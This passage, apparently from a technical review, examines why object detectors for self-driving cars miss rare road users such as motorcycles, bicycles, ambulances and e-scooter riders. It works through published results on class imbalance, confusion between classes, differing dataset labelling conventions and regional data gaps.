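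In *Resolving Class Imbalance in Object Detection with Weighted Cross Entropy Losses*, Phan and Yamamoto (2020) trained a detector on BDD100K, a large set of images from cameras in cars. With one threshold for all classes, set to allow one false alarm per image, the detector found 81.0% of the cars but only 17.2% of the motorcycles and 19.1% of the bicycles. When they retrained it so that an error on a motorcycle counted about 33 times as much as an error on a car, it found 67.1% of the motorcycles and 78.5% of the cars.

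The images and the design of the network were the same both times, so most of the missed motorcycles can't have been too small or too dark to find. Some of the gain may come from better recognition and some from higher scores that now clear the threshold, and recall at a single threshold can't separate the two. (Some of the labels are also poor. Phan and Yamamoto found boxes for "motorcycle" that mostly contain the rider.)

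### Few examples make poor features

Correcting the prior helps only if the network has good evidence. A network trained on ten motorcycles can lower its loss by learning anything those ten images have in common, such as a wet road or a particular camera angle. It then classifies all ten correctly but can miss a new motorcycle on a dry road or seen from a different angle.

*Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) shows that fine-tuning all the weights of a large pretrained model on long-tailed data pulls the features of each class close together on the training images, but the features of scarce classes stay spread out on test images. For example, the evidence for a motorcycle might be 200 to 1 on a training image but only 5 to 1 on a new one. This undermines the prior correction, which assumes that a class produces the same spread of features in testing as in training.

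The network may also learn the surroundings instead of the object. *OFBD* (2026) trained the same small network on a balanced and a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, a set of tiny images in 100 classes, and used heatmaps to separate each object from its background. In the network trained on the long-tailed version, background features had drifted further from those in the balanced network for scarce classes than for common ones. Gradients from the background also had more influence on the training of the scarce classes.

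This was image classification, and heatmaps separate objects from backgrounds only roughly, but the same thing could happen with vehicles. Most of the two-wheelers in nuScenes have no rider, and many are presumably parked. A detector that has partly learned to recognise motorcycles by the kerbs and parking spaces around them would have less evidence when one is moving in the middle of a lane.

Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Tailed Object Detection Pre-training*, argue that networks generally learn simple patterns at the expense of complex ones, and that this hurts scarce classes most because their few examples do little to correct it. Their evidence is indirect. The pretraining method they designed to counter this bias improved results on scarce classes, but the full method also shows the network those classes more often, which could explain some of the improvement.

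### Scarce classes can merge

Two classes with identical weights in the last layer get the same score for every candidate, so the detector can't distinguish them. Fang, He and colleagues (2021) proved in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* that a large enough imbalance pushes the scarce classes towards this state, which they call minority collapse.

The proof covers a simplified network, because whole networks are too complicated to analyse this way. The simplified network keeps the last layer and replaces everything below it with features that the optimiser can choose freely for each training example. The only limits are on the average squared size of the features and of the class weights. If all K classes have the same number of examples, the best solution spreads the directions of the class weights evenly, with a cosine of −1/(K − 1) between any two. For ten classes,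 that is an angle of about 96 degrees.

Fang and colleagues then gave some classes n_A examples each and the others a smaller number, n_B. The theorem concerns the best possible solution under cross-entropy loss, with the number of large and small classes fixed and at least as many features as classes. As the ratio R = n_A/n_B goes to infinity, the difference between the weights of any two small classes goes to zero:

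w_k − w_k′ → 0

Classes with many training examples make up nearly all of the loss, so the solution with the lowest loss uses the limited room to separate those classes from each other and leaves the small classes unseparated.

The proof covers only the limit in which the ratio of large to small class size goes to infinity. Fang and colleagues also solved the simplified problem numerically and found that the small classes merged completely at a finite ratio, but did not prove that this always happens. The same merging occurred in a real network, a common image classifier called ResNet-18, trained on seven large classes and three small ones. The small classes merged completely at a ratio of 5,000 on one dataset and 3,000 on another. At 5,000, each small class had a single training image. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, makes the merging start at a lower ratio.

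Complete merging is unlikely to explain missed motorcycles, because cars outnumber them by only about forty to one. It is more plausible for ambulances, which cars outnumber by 10,000 to 1, but it would cause misnaming, such as an ambulance labelled as a police car, more often than a miss. Still, the angles between small classes start to shrink well before the classes merge. The simplified model also has no background class. Li and colleagues estimate that background typically has 10 to 100 times as many training examples as the object classes, so a detector's training examples are more imbalanced than its box counts.

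In another experiment, more relevant to driving, Fang and colleagues kept the small classes at five or six images each and changed only the size of the large classes. When the large classes had a thousand times as many images as the small ones, the networks did worse on the small classes than when all classes were the same size. In one case, accuracy on the small classes was 5.5%, below the 10% expected from guessing randomly among the ten classes. The networks had assigned many of these images to large classes. Collecting more recordings of ordinary traffic could therefore make a detector worse at detecting motorcycles, even if the number of motorcycles in the data stays the same.

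### Finding an object and naming it

Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN and its extension Mask R-CNN, make it possible to see at which stage a scarce object is missed. The first stage proposes regions that seem to contain an object of any kind. The second stage gives each proposal a class or labels it as background. The detector can miss a scarce vehicle, such as a motorcycle, because the first stage never proposed its region or because the second stage labeled a good proposal as background.

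In *The Devil is in Classification*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2020) trained the same Mask R-CNN on COCO and on LVIS, which draws its images from COCO but has many more classes. Proposal recall was only slightly lower on LVIS than on COCO (51.0 against 55.9), but AP was much lower (18.0 against 32.8). In one image, a detector trained on only seven cargo ships proposed a region around a cargo ship with high confidence but left the ship out of its final detections.

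An overall recall figure could hide trouble with the rarest classes, since few of the objects belong to them. The more convincing test was to keep the detector's proposals but replace the classifier's answers with the true classes. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues froze the rest of the detector and retrained only the classifier, drawing on all classes equally often. The table combines results from their 2019 report and the 2020 paper:

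| Labelled training objects in the class | AP, original classifier | AP, retrained classifier | AP, true classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 0.0 | 13.2 | 39.7 |
| 10 to 99 | 13.3 | 23.1 | 45.1 |
| 100 to 999 | 21.4 | 20.0 | 31.4 |
| 1,000 or more | 27.0 | 23.0 | 29.3 |

Replacing the predicted classes with the true ones raised AP on the scarcest group from 0 to 39.7, but raised it by only 2.3 points on the largest group. The detector had therefore been finding many of the scarce objects but failing to classify them correctly. The last column is an upper limit on what better classification could achieve, because using the true classes also removes false alarms that no real classifier could avoid entirely.

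Retraining the classifier recovered about a third of that ceiling for the scarcest classes. The lower layers had already computed features that could identify some of these objects, but the original classifier was too biased towards common classes to use them. The other two thirds probably reflect a lack of examples, which equal sampling can't make up for. Retraining also lowered AP on the largest group by 4 points.

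Motorcycles in nuScenes are not scarce by the standards of LVIS. Their box count would put them in the bottom row of the table, while ambulances would be in the second. Poor features are therefore the more likely cause of missed ambulances, and a low prior combined with a shared threshold is the more likely cause of missed motorcycles. The comparison is imperfect because many of the motorcycle boxes show the same few motorcycles.

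Li and colleagues got similar results when they retrained only the very last layer and changed it so that classes compete mainly with others of similar size. Box AP for classes with fewer than ten training objects rose from 0 to 11.3. They also counted how often the classifier's top answer for a proposal was right:

| Labelled training objects in the class | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
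| Under 10 | 0% | 2.1% |
| 10 to 99 | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| 100 to 999 | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| 1,000 or more | 45.9% | 35.9% |
| Background | 95.9% | 97.4% |

The scarcest classes gained 11 points of AP even though the top answer was still wrong for 98% of their proposals. This is possible because a correct box can raise AP even with a low score, as long as few false alarms of the same class rank above it. A car that acts only on the top answer would benefit very little.

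Rare objects might be hard to classify for reasons other than rarity, so Wang and colleagues also made some classes artificially scarce. They deleted labels from COCO until some classes had fewer than 20 labelled objects and others still had more than 8,000, then tested on the original validation images. Box AP was 0.0 for the group with the fewest labels and 30.3 for the group with the most. Detectors normally learn these everyday objects without much trouble, so a lack of labels was enough to make the detector fail. However, the experiment somewhat exaggerates the effect, because deleting a label leaves the object in the image. If the image stayed in the training set because of other labels, the detector learned to treat the unlabelled object as background.

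### Newer detectors

Newer training runs of two-stage detectors give similar results. *Instance-Aware Repeat Factor Sampling for Long-Tailed Object Detection* (Yaman, Mahmud and Liu, 2023) reports a box AP of 0.0 on rare LVIS classes and 29.6 on frequent ones for a Mask R-CNN trained without any rebalancing. A deeper network raised AP on the frequent classes by two points but left it at zero on the rare ones. In *Pursuing Better Decision Boundaries for Long-Tailed Object Detection via Category Information Amount* (2025), four detectors trained with plain cross-entropy scored between 1.0 and 2.6 on the rare classes. These results are recent, but the detector design is old. The Swin-B detector mentioned above scored 28.9 on rare classes even before the correction, helped by pretraining and a training scheme that showed rare classes more often.

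Single-stage detectors such as YOLO26 and RetinaNet have no separate step that proposes regions. Alexandridis and colleagues point out that when a detector scores each class independently, the motorcycle score has to separate motorcycles from both other classes and background. If that score is too low and no other class scores well, the output contains no sign of an object, so a failure to classify the motorcycle becomes a miss. The scores of these detectors also reflect how often each class appears in the training data. The correction for frequency and position raised box AP on rare classes from 15.8 to 20.8 in one single-stage detector and from 14.7 to 19.4 in another, while lowering it by less than one point on frequent classes.

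Many recent detectors are transformers of the DETR family. *Probing the 3D Object-Level Understanding of Pre-Trained Detection Transformers* (2026) describes how they start with a fixed number of queries, which are lists of numbers, and refine them by comparing them with the image. One output layer then turns each query into class scores, and another turns it into a box.

In the original DETR, the starting queries are the same for every image. RT-DETR, a faster version, chooses them for each image by estimating class scores early and keeping the candidates with the highest scores. A motorcycle with a low early score might therefore never get a query, and the detector would miss it before the final classification. Wang and colleagues found that detectors find scarce objects but misclassify them. The detectors they studied search without regard to class, so the finding may not hold for RT-DETR.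 One could check by counting how often RT-DETR's starting queries include the motorcycles in an image, compared with equally large and visible cars.

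## Is rarity the cause, or are rare vehicles also harder to see?

Deleting labels from a dataset is enough to make a detector fail on everyday objects, so a shortage of examples can cause misses by itself. But the rare vehicles in driving data may also be harder to detect for other reasons. Bicycles are thin, construction vehicles vary in shape, and police cars look much like other cars. If a detector would do badly on these classes even with plenty of examples, collecting more examples will help less than the class counts suggest.

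Comparing classes that have similar counts but look different is one way to tell these explanations apart.

### Scores on all 18 classes

Ma and colleagues retrained a range of published detectors on 18 nuScenes classes, including those that the official benchmark leaves out. The table gives the mean AP for each of their three groups of classes:

| Detector | Sensors | Over 50,000 boxes | 5,000 to 50,000 | Under 5,000 |
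|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | Cameras | 52.3 | 31.6 | 1.4 |
| CenterPoint | LiDAR | 76.4 | 43.1 | 3.5 |
| BEVFusion | Both | 75.5 | 52.0 | 12.8 |
| CMT | Both | 79.9 | 53.0 | 4.8 |

CMT, a 2023 transformer, does best on the common classes and almost completely fails on the rarest. *FOMO-3D* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) has since reached 27.6 on the rarest classes while matching CMT's 79.9 on the common ones.

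The groups differ in the kinds of object they contain as well as in rarity, so rarity may not explain all of the drop from left to right. The common group consists of cars, trucks, adults, barriers and traffic cones. The rarest consists of emergency vehicles, personal mobility devices such as scooters, children, police officers, pushchairs and debris. Most of these aren't vehicles, several are small, and debris can be almost anything. Motorcycles and bicycles are in the middle group, where CMT's scores range from 34 to 76 and few classes score near the group average of 53.

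### Similar counts, very different scores

Ahmed, Álvarez Casado and colleagues (2026), in *GA-EIRFS*, counted the boxes in the training part of nuScenes and the LiDAR points inside an average box. Their counts can be set beside the AP that Ma and colleagues report for each vehicle class:

| Vehicle class | Training boxes | LiDAR points per box | AP, CenterPoint | AP, CMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 339,949 | 98 | 88.1 | 88.6 |
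| Truck | 65,262 | 210 | 62.7 | 65.2 |
| Trailer | 19,202 | 240 | 40.2 | 46.5 |
| Bus | 12,286 | 312 | 70.8 | 76.4 |
| Construction vehicle | 11,050 | 104 | 24.5 | 36.9 |
| Motorcycle | 8,846 | 41 | 62.8 | 76.3 |
| Bicycle | 8,185 | 17 | 48.5 | 66.7 |

The last four classes have similar counts, but CMT's AP for them ranges from 36.9 to 76.4. Construction vehicles have more training boxes than motorcycles but score 39 points lower. Trucks have seven times as many boxes as motorcycles and also score lower with CMT. This is consistent with test-track results, where cars gave poor warnings for large trucks.

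A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). In this table, the rank correlation between the number of boxes and AP is 0.39 for CenterPoint and 0.21 for CMT. Without cars, it drops to 0.03 and −0.26. The number of LiDAR points has a rank correlation of zero with CenterPoint's AP, even though CenterPoint uses only LiDAR. Seven classes are too few to estimate a correlation well, but they are enough to show that neither the number of boxes nor the number of LiDAR points determines AP by itself.

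Varied shape is the most likely reason construction vehicles score low. An excavator with its arm out, a road roller and a small loader all share one label, and this class had the most irregular box sizes in nuScenes's own analysis. *SemLT3D* (Vo, Vo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about trailers and debris. Length probably matters too, because nuScenes compares the centres of boxes, and the centre of a long vehicle is hard to place when only one end is visible. But buses are also long, and they score about as well as motorcycles, perhaps because most buses look alike.

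*Automated sign detection across the Electronic Babylonian Library* (2026), which trained a detector on 173 classes of cuneiform sign, shows a similar pattern. The largest class, a catch-all for unclear signs, had 10,740 examples but an AP of only 12. Most of the ten scarcest classes had about 100 examples each and reached 23 to 30, not far below the other common classes, which scored 26 to 38. Three classes with fewer than 100 examples scored 9 or less. A hundred examples may be plenty for a sign that always looks much the same but far too few for construction vehicles.

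### Resemblance to a common class

CMT's AP is 88.6 for cars and 6.9 for emergency vehicles. A police car is about as large as any other car and should return about as many LiDAR points, so being hard to see can't explain a gap of 82 points. The remaining explanations are rarity and resemblance to ordinary cars. Vo and colleagues note that a police car can look like an ordinary car from some angles, and LiDAR shows little of its paintwork. But CMT, which also uses six cameras, did no better than CenterPoint, which scored 10.3. The markings must have been visible in many images, so CMT had apparently not learned to use them.

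Children and pushchairs, which both have fewer than 5,000 boxes, show how much resemblance to a common class matters among rare classes. CMT fails on both, but better detectors do much better on pushchairs. Yang and colleagues report 40.1 for pushchairs and 29.8 for children, and Ma and colleagues' best detector scored 37.7 for pushchairs and 8.8 for children. Pushchairs don't look like any common class, but Ma and colleagues suggest that a small child close to the camera looks like a tall adult further away.

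When a network can't tell classes apart, its scores for them settle at their relative frequencies. A rare vehicle is therefore at a much greater disadvantage if it looks like a common class than if it looks like another rare one, and some missed detections are due to rarity and resemblance together.

### Missed, or found under another name?

Ma and colleagues provide three kinds of evidence on how often detectors miss rare objects and how often they misname them, but none fully answers the question.

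Their confusion matrix shows how CenterPoint mislabels objects after its detections are filtered with a camera detector. Trucks, construction vehicles and emergency vehicles are most often mistaken for cars. Bicycles and motorcycles sometimes are too, but Ma and colleagues think this is partly because they stand near cars. The matrix pairs a detection with any related object whose centre is within 2 metres, so a parked car's box can be paired with the bicycle beside it. The matrix leaves out detections that match nothing. It also leaves out objects that get no box, so it can't give a miss rate.

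Hierarchical AP, the version that doesn't count confusions between related classes as false alarms, is meant to give partial credit for reasonable mistakes, such as calling a child an adult. But the score for each class uses only the boxes labeled with that class. If the detector finds a motorcycle but labels it "car", the box no longer lowers the car score because it is ignored, but the motorcycle still counts as missed because no box is labeled "motorcycle".

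So a rise from ordinary to hierarchical AP shows how often detectors give a class name to the wrong object, not how often they misname objects of that class. Ma and colleagues take the rise as a sign that detectors often find rare objects but misclassify them, which may well be true but isn't what the metric measures. Yang and colleagues describe the most lenient version as ignoring class altogether, but then every class would get the same score, and theirs range from 39.7 for construction vehicles to 91.5 for adults.

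In the detector of Yang and colleagues, ignoring confusions with other kinds of pedestrian raises the AP for children from 29.8 to 59.2, so many of its "child" boxes are on adults or other people. For CMT, ignoring confusions with other vehicles raises AP only from 76.3 to 77.2 for motorcycles and from 36.9 to 38.8 for construction vehicles. Mislabeling other vehicles as "construction vehicle" is therefore not the main reason that class has such a low AP.

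The recall figures are the closest we have to a count of misses. When any vehicle label counted as correct, CenterPoint found 85.5% of vehicles and CMT found 86.4%. But if these figures pool all vehicles, they are almost no guide to how many motorcycles were missed, because motorcycles make up 1.9% of the vehicle boxes in the table above. A detector could miss every motorcycle and still find 98% of vehicles.

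CMT's AP for motorcycles gives a better bound on how many it misses. Missed objects limit how high AP can go, and under the nuScenes formula an AP of 76.3 is possible only if the full list of detections includes at least 79% of the motorcycles, correctly named and within 4 metres of their true positions. So at most about a fifth can be missing or misnamed. The full list uses a very low confidence threshold, and a car using a stricter one would miss more.

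### Bicycles at night

Darkness and rain make all objects harder to see, but some more than others. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Bias for Vulnerable Road Users by Addressing Class Imbalance*, Katare, Noguero and colleagues (2025) used two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet, and a vision transformer to compare pedestrians, bicycles and motorcycles in nuScenes. By their count, adult pedestrians make up 21.6% of the labelled objects, bicycles 2.46% and motorcycles 2.42%. They started with training sets in which one class supplied 67% of the examples and the other two split the rest equally, then adjusted the ratio until all three were equal.

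Katare, Noguero and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Bias for Vulnerable Classes*, an earlier version of the study, list ResNet18's results as IoU in percent:

| Test images | Pedestrians | Bicycles | Motorcycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 86.1 | 53.6 | 76.4 |
| Night | 78.5 | 8.3 | 40.7 |
| Bad weather | 67.3 | 7.5 | 18.9 |
| Rotated | 85.7 | 52.8 | 76.1 |
| Mixed | 72.1 | 12.4 | 21.4 |

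Bicycles and motorcycles are equally common in the data, but bicycles score 23 points lower in normal conditions and 32 points lower at night. The same small error lowers IoU more for a narrow box than for a wide one, which could explain part of the gap. It can't explain the whole gap, because SqueezeNet's average precision differs by nearly as much, with 54.7 for bicycles and 77.8 for motorcycles in normal conditions.

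The night results are harder to interpret. Bicycles lose 45 points in the dark and pedestrians only 8, although pedestrians are also narrow and usually carry no lights. A bicycle's thin frame may disappear against a dark background while a person remains a solid shape. Or the training images may include many pedestrians at night but hardly any bicycles. Rarity would then explain the drop, even if the training set has enough bicycles overall. Counting the bicycles in the night training images would help decide between these explanations.

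To reduce the differences, Katare and colleagues weighted each error by the inverse of the class's share, so that an error on a bicycle counted about nine times as much as one on a pedestrian. They also showed the models scarce classes more often and added rotated and flipped images. Mean IoU rose from 71.3 to 75.6 for ResNet18 and from 74.9 to 79.2 for the transformer. The nuScenes detection score, which combines mAP with errors in position, size and movement, rose from 80.6 to 83.7 for ResNet18 and from 83.8 to 87.1 for the transformer. These scores are averages over the classes, so they don't show how much the results for bicycles improved.

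The published version adds tests with larger detectors, with mixed results. CenterPoint's mAP on Argoverse 2 rose from 37.4 to 45.2. But in another test of CenterPoint, precision and recall fell for every class after the same kind of treatment, and AP fell from 80 to 77 for cars and from 47 to 45 for bicycles.

Katare and colleagues measured how selectively the units inside a network respond to each class by comparing a unit's response to that class with its average response to all classes. Selectivity still differed between classes when each had the same number of examples. In the overall results for ResNet18, it was 0.80 for pedestrians, 0.72 for motorcycles and 0.67 for bicycles, the same order as the detection scores. Something about bicycles seems to make them harder to learn even when they are not scarce, though the bicycle examples may still be less varied if many of the boxes show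 the same parked bicycles.

The finding that darkness reduces performance most on two-wheelers is more believable than any single number in the results. The networks are small, the main comparison has only three classes, and the "cyclist" class is the nuScenes label for bicycles, most of which have no rider. Katare and colleagues give counts of 17,060 bicycles and 2,281 personal mobility devices, but the dataset's own table has 11,859 and 395. The larger numbers may come from the companion set nuImages, in which case the weights would not quite fit the training data. One column of the ResNet18 results is labelled as the nuScenes detection score but is the mean of the three IoU values in each row.

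### Distance, occlusion and LiDAR points

If rare vehicles were usually far away or hidden behind other objects, their low scores might have little to do with training. Ma and colleagues measured how distance and occlusion affect detection, averaged over the 18 classes. CMT's AP falls from 56.9 for objects within 10 metres to 39.8 at 20 to 30 metres, and CenterPoint's falls from 60.3 to 36.0. Occlusion reduces detection mainly when it is severe. CenterPoint detects 80% of objects that are almost fully visible, 79% of those that are about half visible, and 66% of those that are less than 40% visible.

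These effects are large, but CMT's common and rarest groups differ by 75 points. Distance could not account for that gap even if every rare object were at the far end of the range and every common one were next to the car. Within 10 metres, where nearly everything is easy to see, CMT still averages only 56.9.

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether rare classes are harder for LiDAR by giving each of the ten official nuScenes classes a difficulty score between 0 and 1. The score is high for classes whose objects return few points, have surfaces facing many directions, or have points spread thinly over them. It hardly correlates with rarity (correlation 0.16, p = 0.65). Trailers and buses are rare but score only about 0.34 each, while pedestrians are common and score 0.81.

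Two-wheelers are the exception because they are both rare and hard to detect. Bicycles have the highest difficulty of all, 0.82, and motorcycles the third highest, 0.72. The average bicycle box contains 17 LiDAR points, compared with 98 for the average car box. Cameras partly make up for the shortage of LiDAR points. When Ma and colleagues combined a slightly improved CenterPoint with a camera detector, AP rose from 50.2 to 70.0 for bicycles and from 63.2 to 75.9 for motorcycles, but fell slightly for cars. Part of the gain may come from the camera detector's pretraining on other images, which showed many more objects than nuScenes contains.

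A detector can learn more from LiDAR data even about classes that the sensor captures poorly. Ahmed and colleagues retrained CenterPoint, showing it recordings with scarce and difficult classes more often. In one pair of runs, AP for bicycles rose from 30.6 to 35.9. Detection of bicycles and motorcycles improved in all four pairs of runs, two with CenterPoint and two with another detector. The sensor and the test recordings stayed the same, so at least this part of the shortfall came from training.

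The study also compares this with sampling by rarity alone, which supposedly gave the same mAP as ordinary training, to four decimal places, in both runs. That is odd, because changing which images a network trains on almost always shifts its results slightly. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that rarity alone doesn't matter.

Other kinds of images show a similar mixture of causes. *Smelly, dense, and spreaded* (2025), a study of smell-related objects in artworks, found a rank correlation of 0.38 between a class's AP and its number of training examples, and 0.43 between AP and object size. A correlation of 0.38 accounts for about 14% of the variation in the ranking. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) found a correlation of 0.41 between object size and detection accuracy in ordinary photographs. Size and count both matter in these datasets, but most of the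 variation comes from something else.

### How much does rarity explain?

Rarity probably explains most of the gap for the rarest classes. The best evidence is an experiment in which Yang and colleagues kept the same cameras and LiDAR but changed the model their detector used to process camera images. With a model trained on nuImages, where the rare classes are also rare, mAP on the rarest group was 12.2. With a model pretrained on billions of images and captions from the web, it was 27.6. mAP on the common group was about 80 with both models. The recordings must therefore have contained enough information to recognise many of the rare objects, but the driving data had too few examples for a detector to learn how to use it.

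The two camera models also differ in size and design, so not all of the 15 points come from having seen more examples. Vo and colleagues report a similar result with the same limitation. Using a larger, pretrained network raised their camera-only detector's score from 6.0 to 20.8 on the rarest classes, but also raised its score on the common ones by 11 points.

Comparing datasets is less informative. CenterPoint scores 30.2 on the rarest classes of Argoverse 2 and 3.5 on those of nuScenes. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to Argoverse 2 having more examples of each rare class, which is plausible, but the datasets also differ in their classes and recordings.

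The pretraining that helped with children and police officers did not help with construction vehicles. CMT scores 36.9 on them, the combined detector of Ma and colleagues 35.3, and that of Yang and colleagues 36.6. The last result is weaker evidence, because Yang and colleagues let the web-trained model propose new boxes only for other classes. Motorcycles do well with fewer boxes, so the total number of boxes is not the problem. But the 11,050 construction-vehicle boxes are spread over many types of machine, which may leave only a few hundred for each type. If so, most types are rare even though the class is not, and more examples would help only if they showed the rare types.

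The accuracy gap between motorcycles and cars is smaller than the motorcycle count suggests. CMT's AP is 12 points lower for motorcycles than for cars, and that difference includes the effects of scarcity, small size and sparse LiDAR returns. Rarity probably accounts for no more than 12 points, because motorcycles seem unlikely to be easier to detect than cars at equal counts. The gap can be far larger when all classes share one confidence threshold, but Phan and Yamamoto closed most of it by reweighting the loss. Rarity seems to harm motorcycle detection more by lowering confidence scores than by leaving the detector unable to recognise motorcycles.

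A fairly simple experiment would give a better estimate. Researchers could remove recordings from nuScenes until only about 8,800 car boxes are left, add recordings without cars to keep the amount of background the same, and retrain CMT. If CMT's AP for cars fell to about 76, rarity would be enough to explain the whole gap between cars and motorcycles. If it stayed near 88, the cause would have to be something about motorcycles themselves.

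## What happens with vehicles the labels do not describe?

A detector can output only the class names in its training data. Many vehicles have no class of their own. Examples are e-scooters, if the data was recorded before they were common, and auto-rickshaws (three-wheeled taxis), if the data comes from American streets. Others have a label that fits badly, such as a flatbed trailer labelled "vehicle". How a detector responds to either kind depends largely on what the annotators did with similar vehicles.

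### Merging, dropping and ignoring classes

The boxes in Waymo's public driving dataset are labeled vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist or sign, according to *Waymo Open Dataset* in the documentation for the py123d software library. A detector trained on them can find an ambulance but can't identify it as one. Waymo also publishes finer segmentation labels that separate motorcycles, motorcyclists, bicycles and bicyclists, but a detector trained only on the boxes doesn't use them.

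Caesar and colleagues map adults, children, construction workers and police officers to a single "pedestrian" class in the ten-class nuScenes benchmark. The benchmark has no class for ambulances, police cars, pushchairs, wheelchairs or personal mobility devices.

Objects without a class usually count as background in training. Suppose a candidate on an ambulance scores 0.6 for "truck". Training would push that score up by 0.4 if the ambulance were labeled "truck", but pushes it down by 0.6 if the ambulance has no label, so the detector learns not to detect ambulances. The effect must be small in nuScenes because it has so few ambulances, but it would be larger for a vehicle that is common on the road and missing from the labels.

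Researchers can also remove objects from training. The nuScenes annotators did not draw a separate box around each bicycle in a rack, so Caesar and colleagues deleted all LiDAR points inside racks before training. Their LiDAR detector therefore learned neither to detect those bicycles nor to treat them as background.

Merging classes gives each merged class more examples, but it can hide a detector's complete failure on one of the original classes. Suppose a test has 10,000 pedestrians, 100 of them children, and a detector finds 90% of the adults and none of the children. Its recall for "pedestrian" is 89.1%. Finding 90% of the children as well would raise it only to 90%.

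When Ma and colleagues retrained CenterPoint with separate labels for children and adults, its AP for children was 0.1. The detector may still have found many of the children but labeled them as adults. A score that combines the two groups can't show whether this happened, because adults dominate it.

### Is a cyclist one object or two?

Datasets also differ in whether they label a two-wheeler and its rider separately or together. *D²-City* (2019), a set of dashcam videos, has one box for the bicycle and another for the rider, linked by a shared number. *SemanticKITTI* (2019), which labels LiDAR points, combines them because a single scan has too few points to tell the rider from the vehicle. *MicroVision* (Rasch and Pai, 2026), a dataset from Gothenburg, combines them only if the person is travelling with the vehicle or getting on it.

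| Dataset | Person riding a bicycle | Person pushing a bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| *D²-City* | Person and bicycle, linked | Person and bicycle |
| *SemanticKITTI* | Bicyclist | Bicyclist, if within arm's reach |
| Rasch and Pai | Cyclist | Pedestrian and bicycle |

Datasets have different rules for labeling people with bicycles. Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle when the Uber car hit her in Tempe, would be a pedestrian under one rule and a bicyclist under another. *Argoverse* (2019) uses "bicyclist" only for someone actively riding. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of road datasets, mentions one dataset that counts cyclists as pedestrians and another that puts a rider and her passenger in a single cyclist box.

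These differences affect scores when researchers train on one dataset and test on another. Say a bicycle is 1.1 metres tall and the top of its rider's head is at 1.8 metres. If the boxes with and without the rider are equally wide, their IoU is 1.1/1.8, or 0.61. Many benchmarks average AP over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, and a detection with this IoU would pass only three of them, even though the detector found the bicycle.

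One label can also cover both easy and hard objects. In 2020 PointPillars, an early LiDAR detector, had an AP of 1 out of 100 for nuScenes bicycles. When Caesar and colleagues counted only bicycles on roads and pavements, its AP rose to 30, probably because the other bicycles were mostly parked and partly hidden. Newer detectors do much better on the full class (CMT reaches 66.7), but a single bicycle score is still a poor guide to how well a detector finds the bicycles a car is likely to hit.

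### E-scooter riders taken for pedestrians

An e-scooter rider looks like a standing person from a distance. *Detection of E-scooter Riders in Naturalistic Scenes* (Apurv, Tian and Sherony, 2021) used YOLOv3, an older detector trained on COCO, which has no e-scooter class. The detector labelled the riders "person". In 276 street images, it found 140 of 171 riders (82%) and 622 of 985 pedestrians (63%). It missed riders less often than pedestrians even though riders had no label of their own, but the riders may have been closer to the camera.

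Apurv and colleagues then trained a second network to classify an enlarged crop around each detected person by whether that person was on an e-scooter. It was right for 127 of the 140 riders YOLOv3 had detected. YOLOv3 had missed the other 31 of the 171 riders, so the second network had no crops of them to classify.

Mistaking an e-scooter rider for a pedestrian matters mainly because their speeds differ. Moving pedestrians in nuScenes average 1.3 metres per second, according to Caesar and colleagues. E-scooters can reach 45 km/h, or 12.5 metres per second, according to *E-Scooter Rider Detection and Classification in Dense Urban Environments* (Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues, 2022). In two seconds, a typical pedestrian covers 2.6 metres and an e-scooter at top speed covers 25. Software that measures the rider's speed would avoid most of the resulting error in predicting the rider's position,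 but it needs several good detections first, and parked cars often hide riders in city traffic.

Adding labels seems to solve much of the problem. Rasch and Pai labelled 5,091 e-scooter riders and trained three detectors. The best, a transformer called RF-DETR, had an average precision of 88.9 for e-scooter riders, compared with 81.3 for cyclists and 62.9 for pedestrians, many of whom were small and far away. No detector scored above 57.4 for small e-scooter riders.

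These results come from one city, mostly in daylight, with the camera carried by a pedestrian or mounted on a handlebar. Rasch and Pai also left out mopeds and large cargo cycles because they were too rare, so a detector trained on this dataset has no class for them.

### Auto-rickshaws and local traffic

*IDD* (2018), a dataset of Indian roads, has a far higher share of motorcycles than the German dataset Cityscapes, and more of its motorcycles carry several people. *BD-HazardVLM* (2026), a study of road scenes in Bangladesh, still describes geographic coverage as a central limitation of driving data.

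The most informative recent tests use street cameras in Bengaluru, India. In *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models*, Sharma, Mhatre and colleagues (2025) compared detectors trained on COCO with the same designs trained on local images. The COCO-trained detectors did not recognise three-wheelers at all. For cars, buses and trucks, the best detector's mAP was 40 with COCO training and 67 with local training. COCO includes all three of these classes, so unfamiliar vehicle types can't directly explain the 27-point gap. Crowding, camera angle and the appearance of local vehicles are more likely causes.

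The same group's larger dataset has 14 vehicle classes, including auto-rickshaws and a type of minibus called a tempo traveller. *BMD-45* (Sharma, Mhatre and colleagues, 2026) reports an mAP of 33.6 for detectors trained on Chinese highway recordings and 83.8 for those trained locally. It says the gap persists after accounting for vehicle types missing from the Chinese data.

Training data from the right country is not enough. On a separate set of 3,000 Bengaluru images, the best detector trained on Indian dashcam images scored 46, while the best trained on Indian street-camera images scored 39. The street-camera dataset had roughly the right camera angle, but it was small and covered few viewpoints. A detector that searches for objects named in text, with no local training, scored 13.

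These tests probably overstate how badly an outside detector would do in ordinary Bengaluru traffic. The researchers picked crowded images on which detectors disagreed. In both datasets, annotators also started from boxes proposed by a locally trained RT-DETR detector, which may favour similar detectors.

The cameras were also on poles, several metres higher than a car's camera, so it's unclear how much of the effect came from the country and how much from the viewpoint. In the original nuScenes tests from 2020, three detectors lost at most 8% of their mAP on images from Singapore compared with the full validation set. This is weak evidence that detectors transfer well between countries, because the three had been trained on data from both Singapore and Boston.

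### CODA and objects outside the classes

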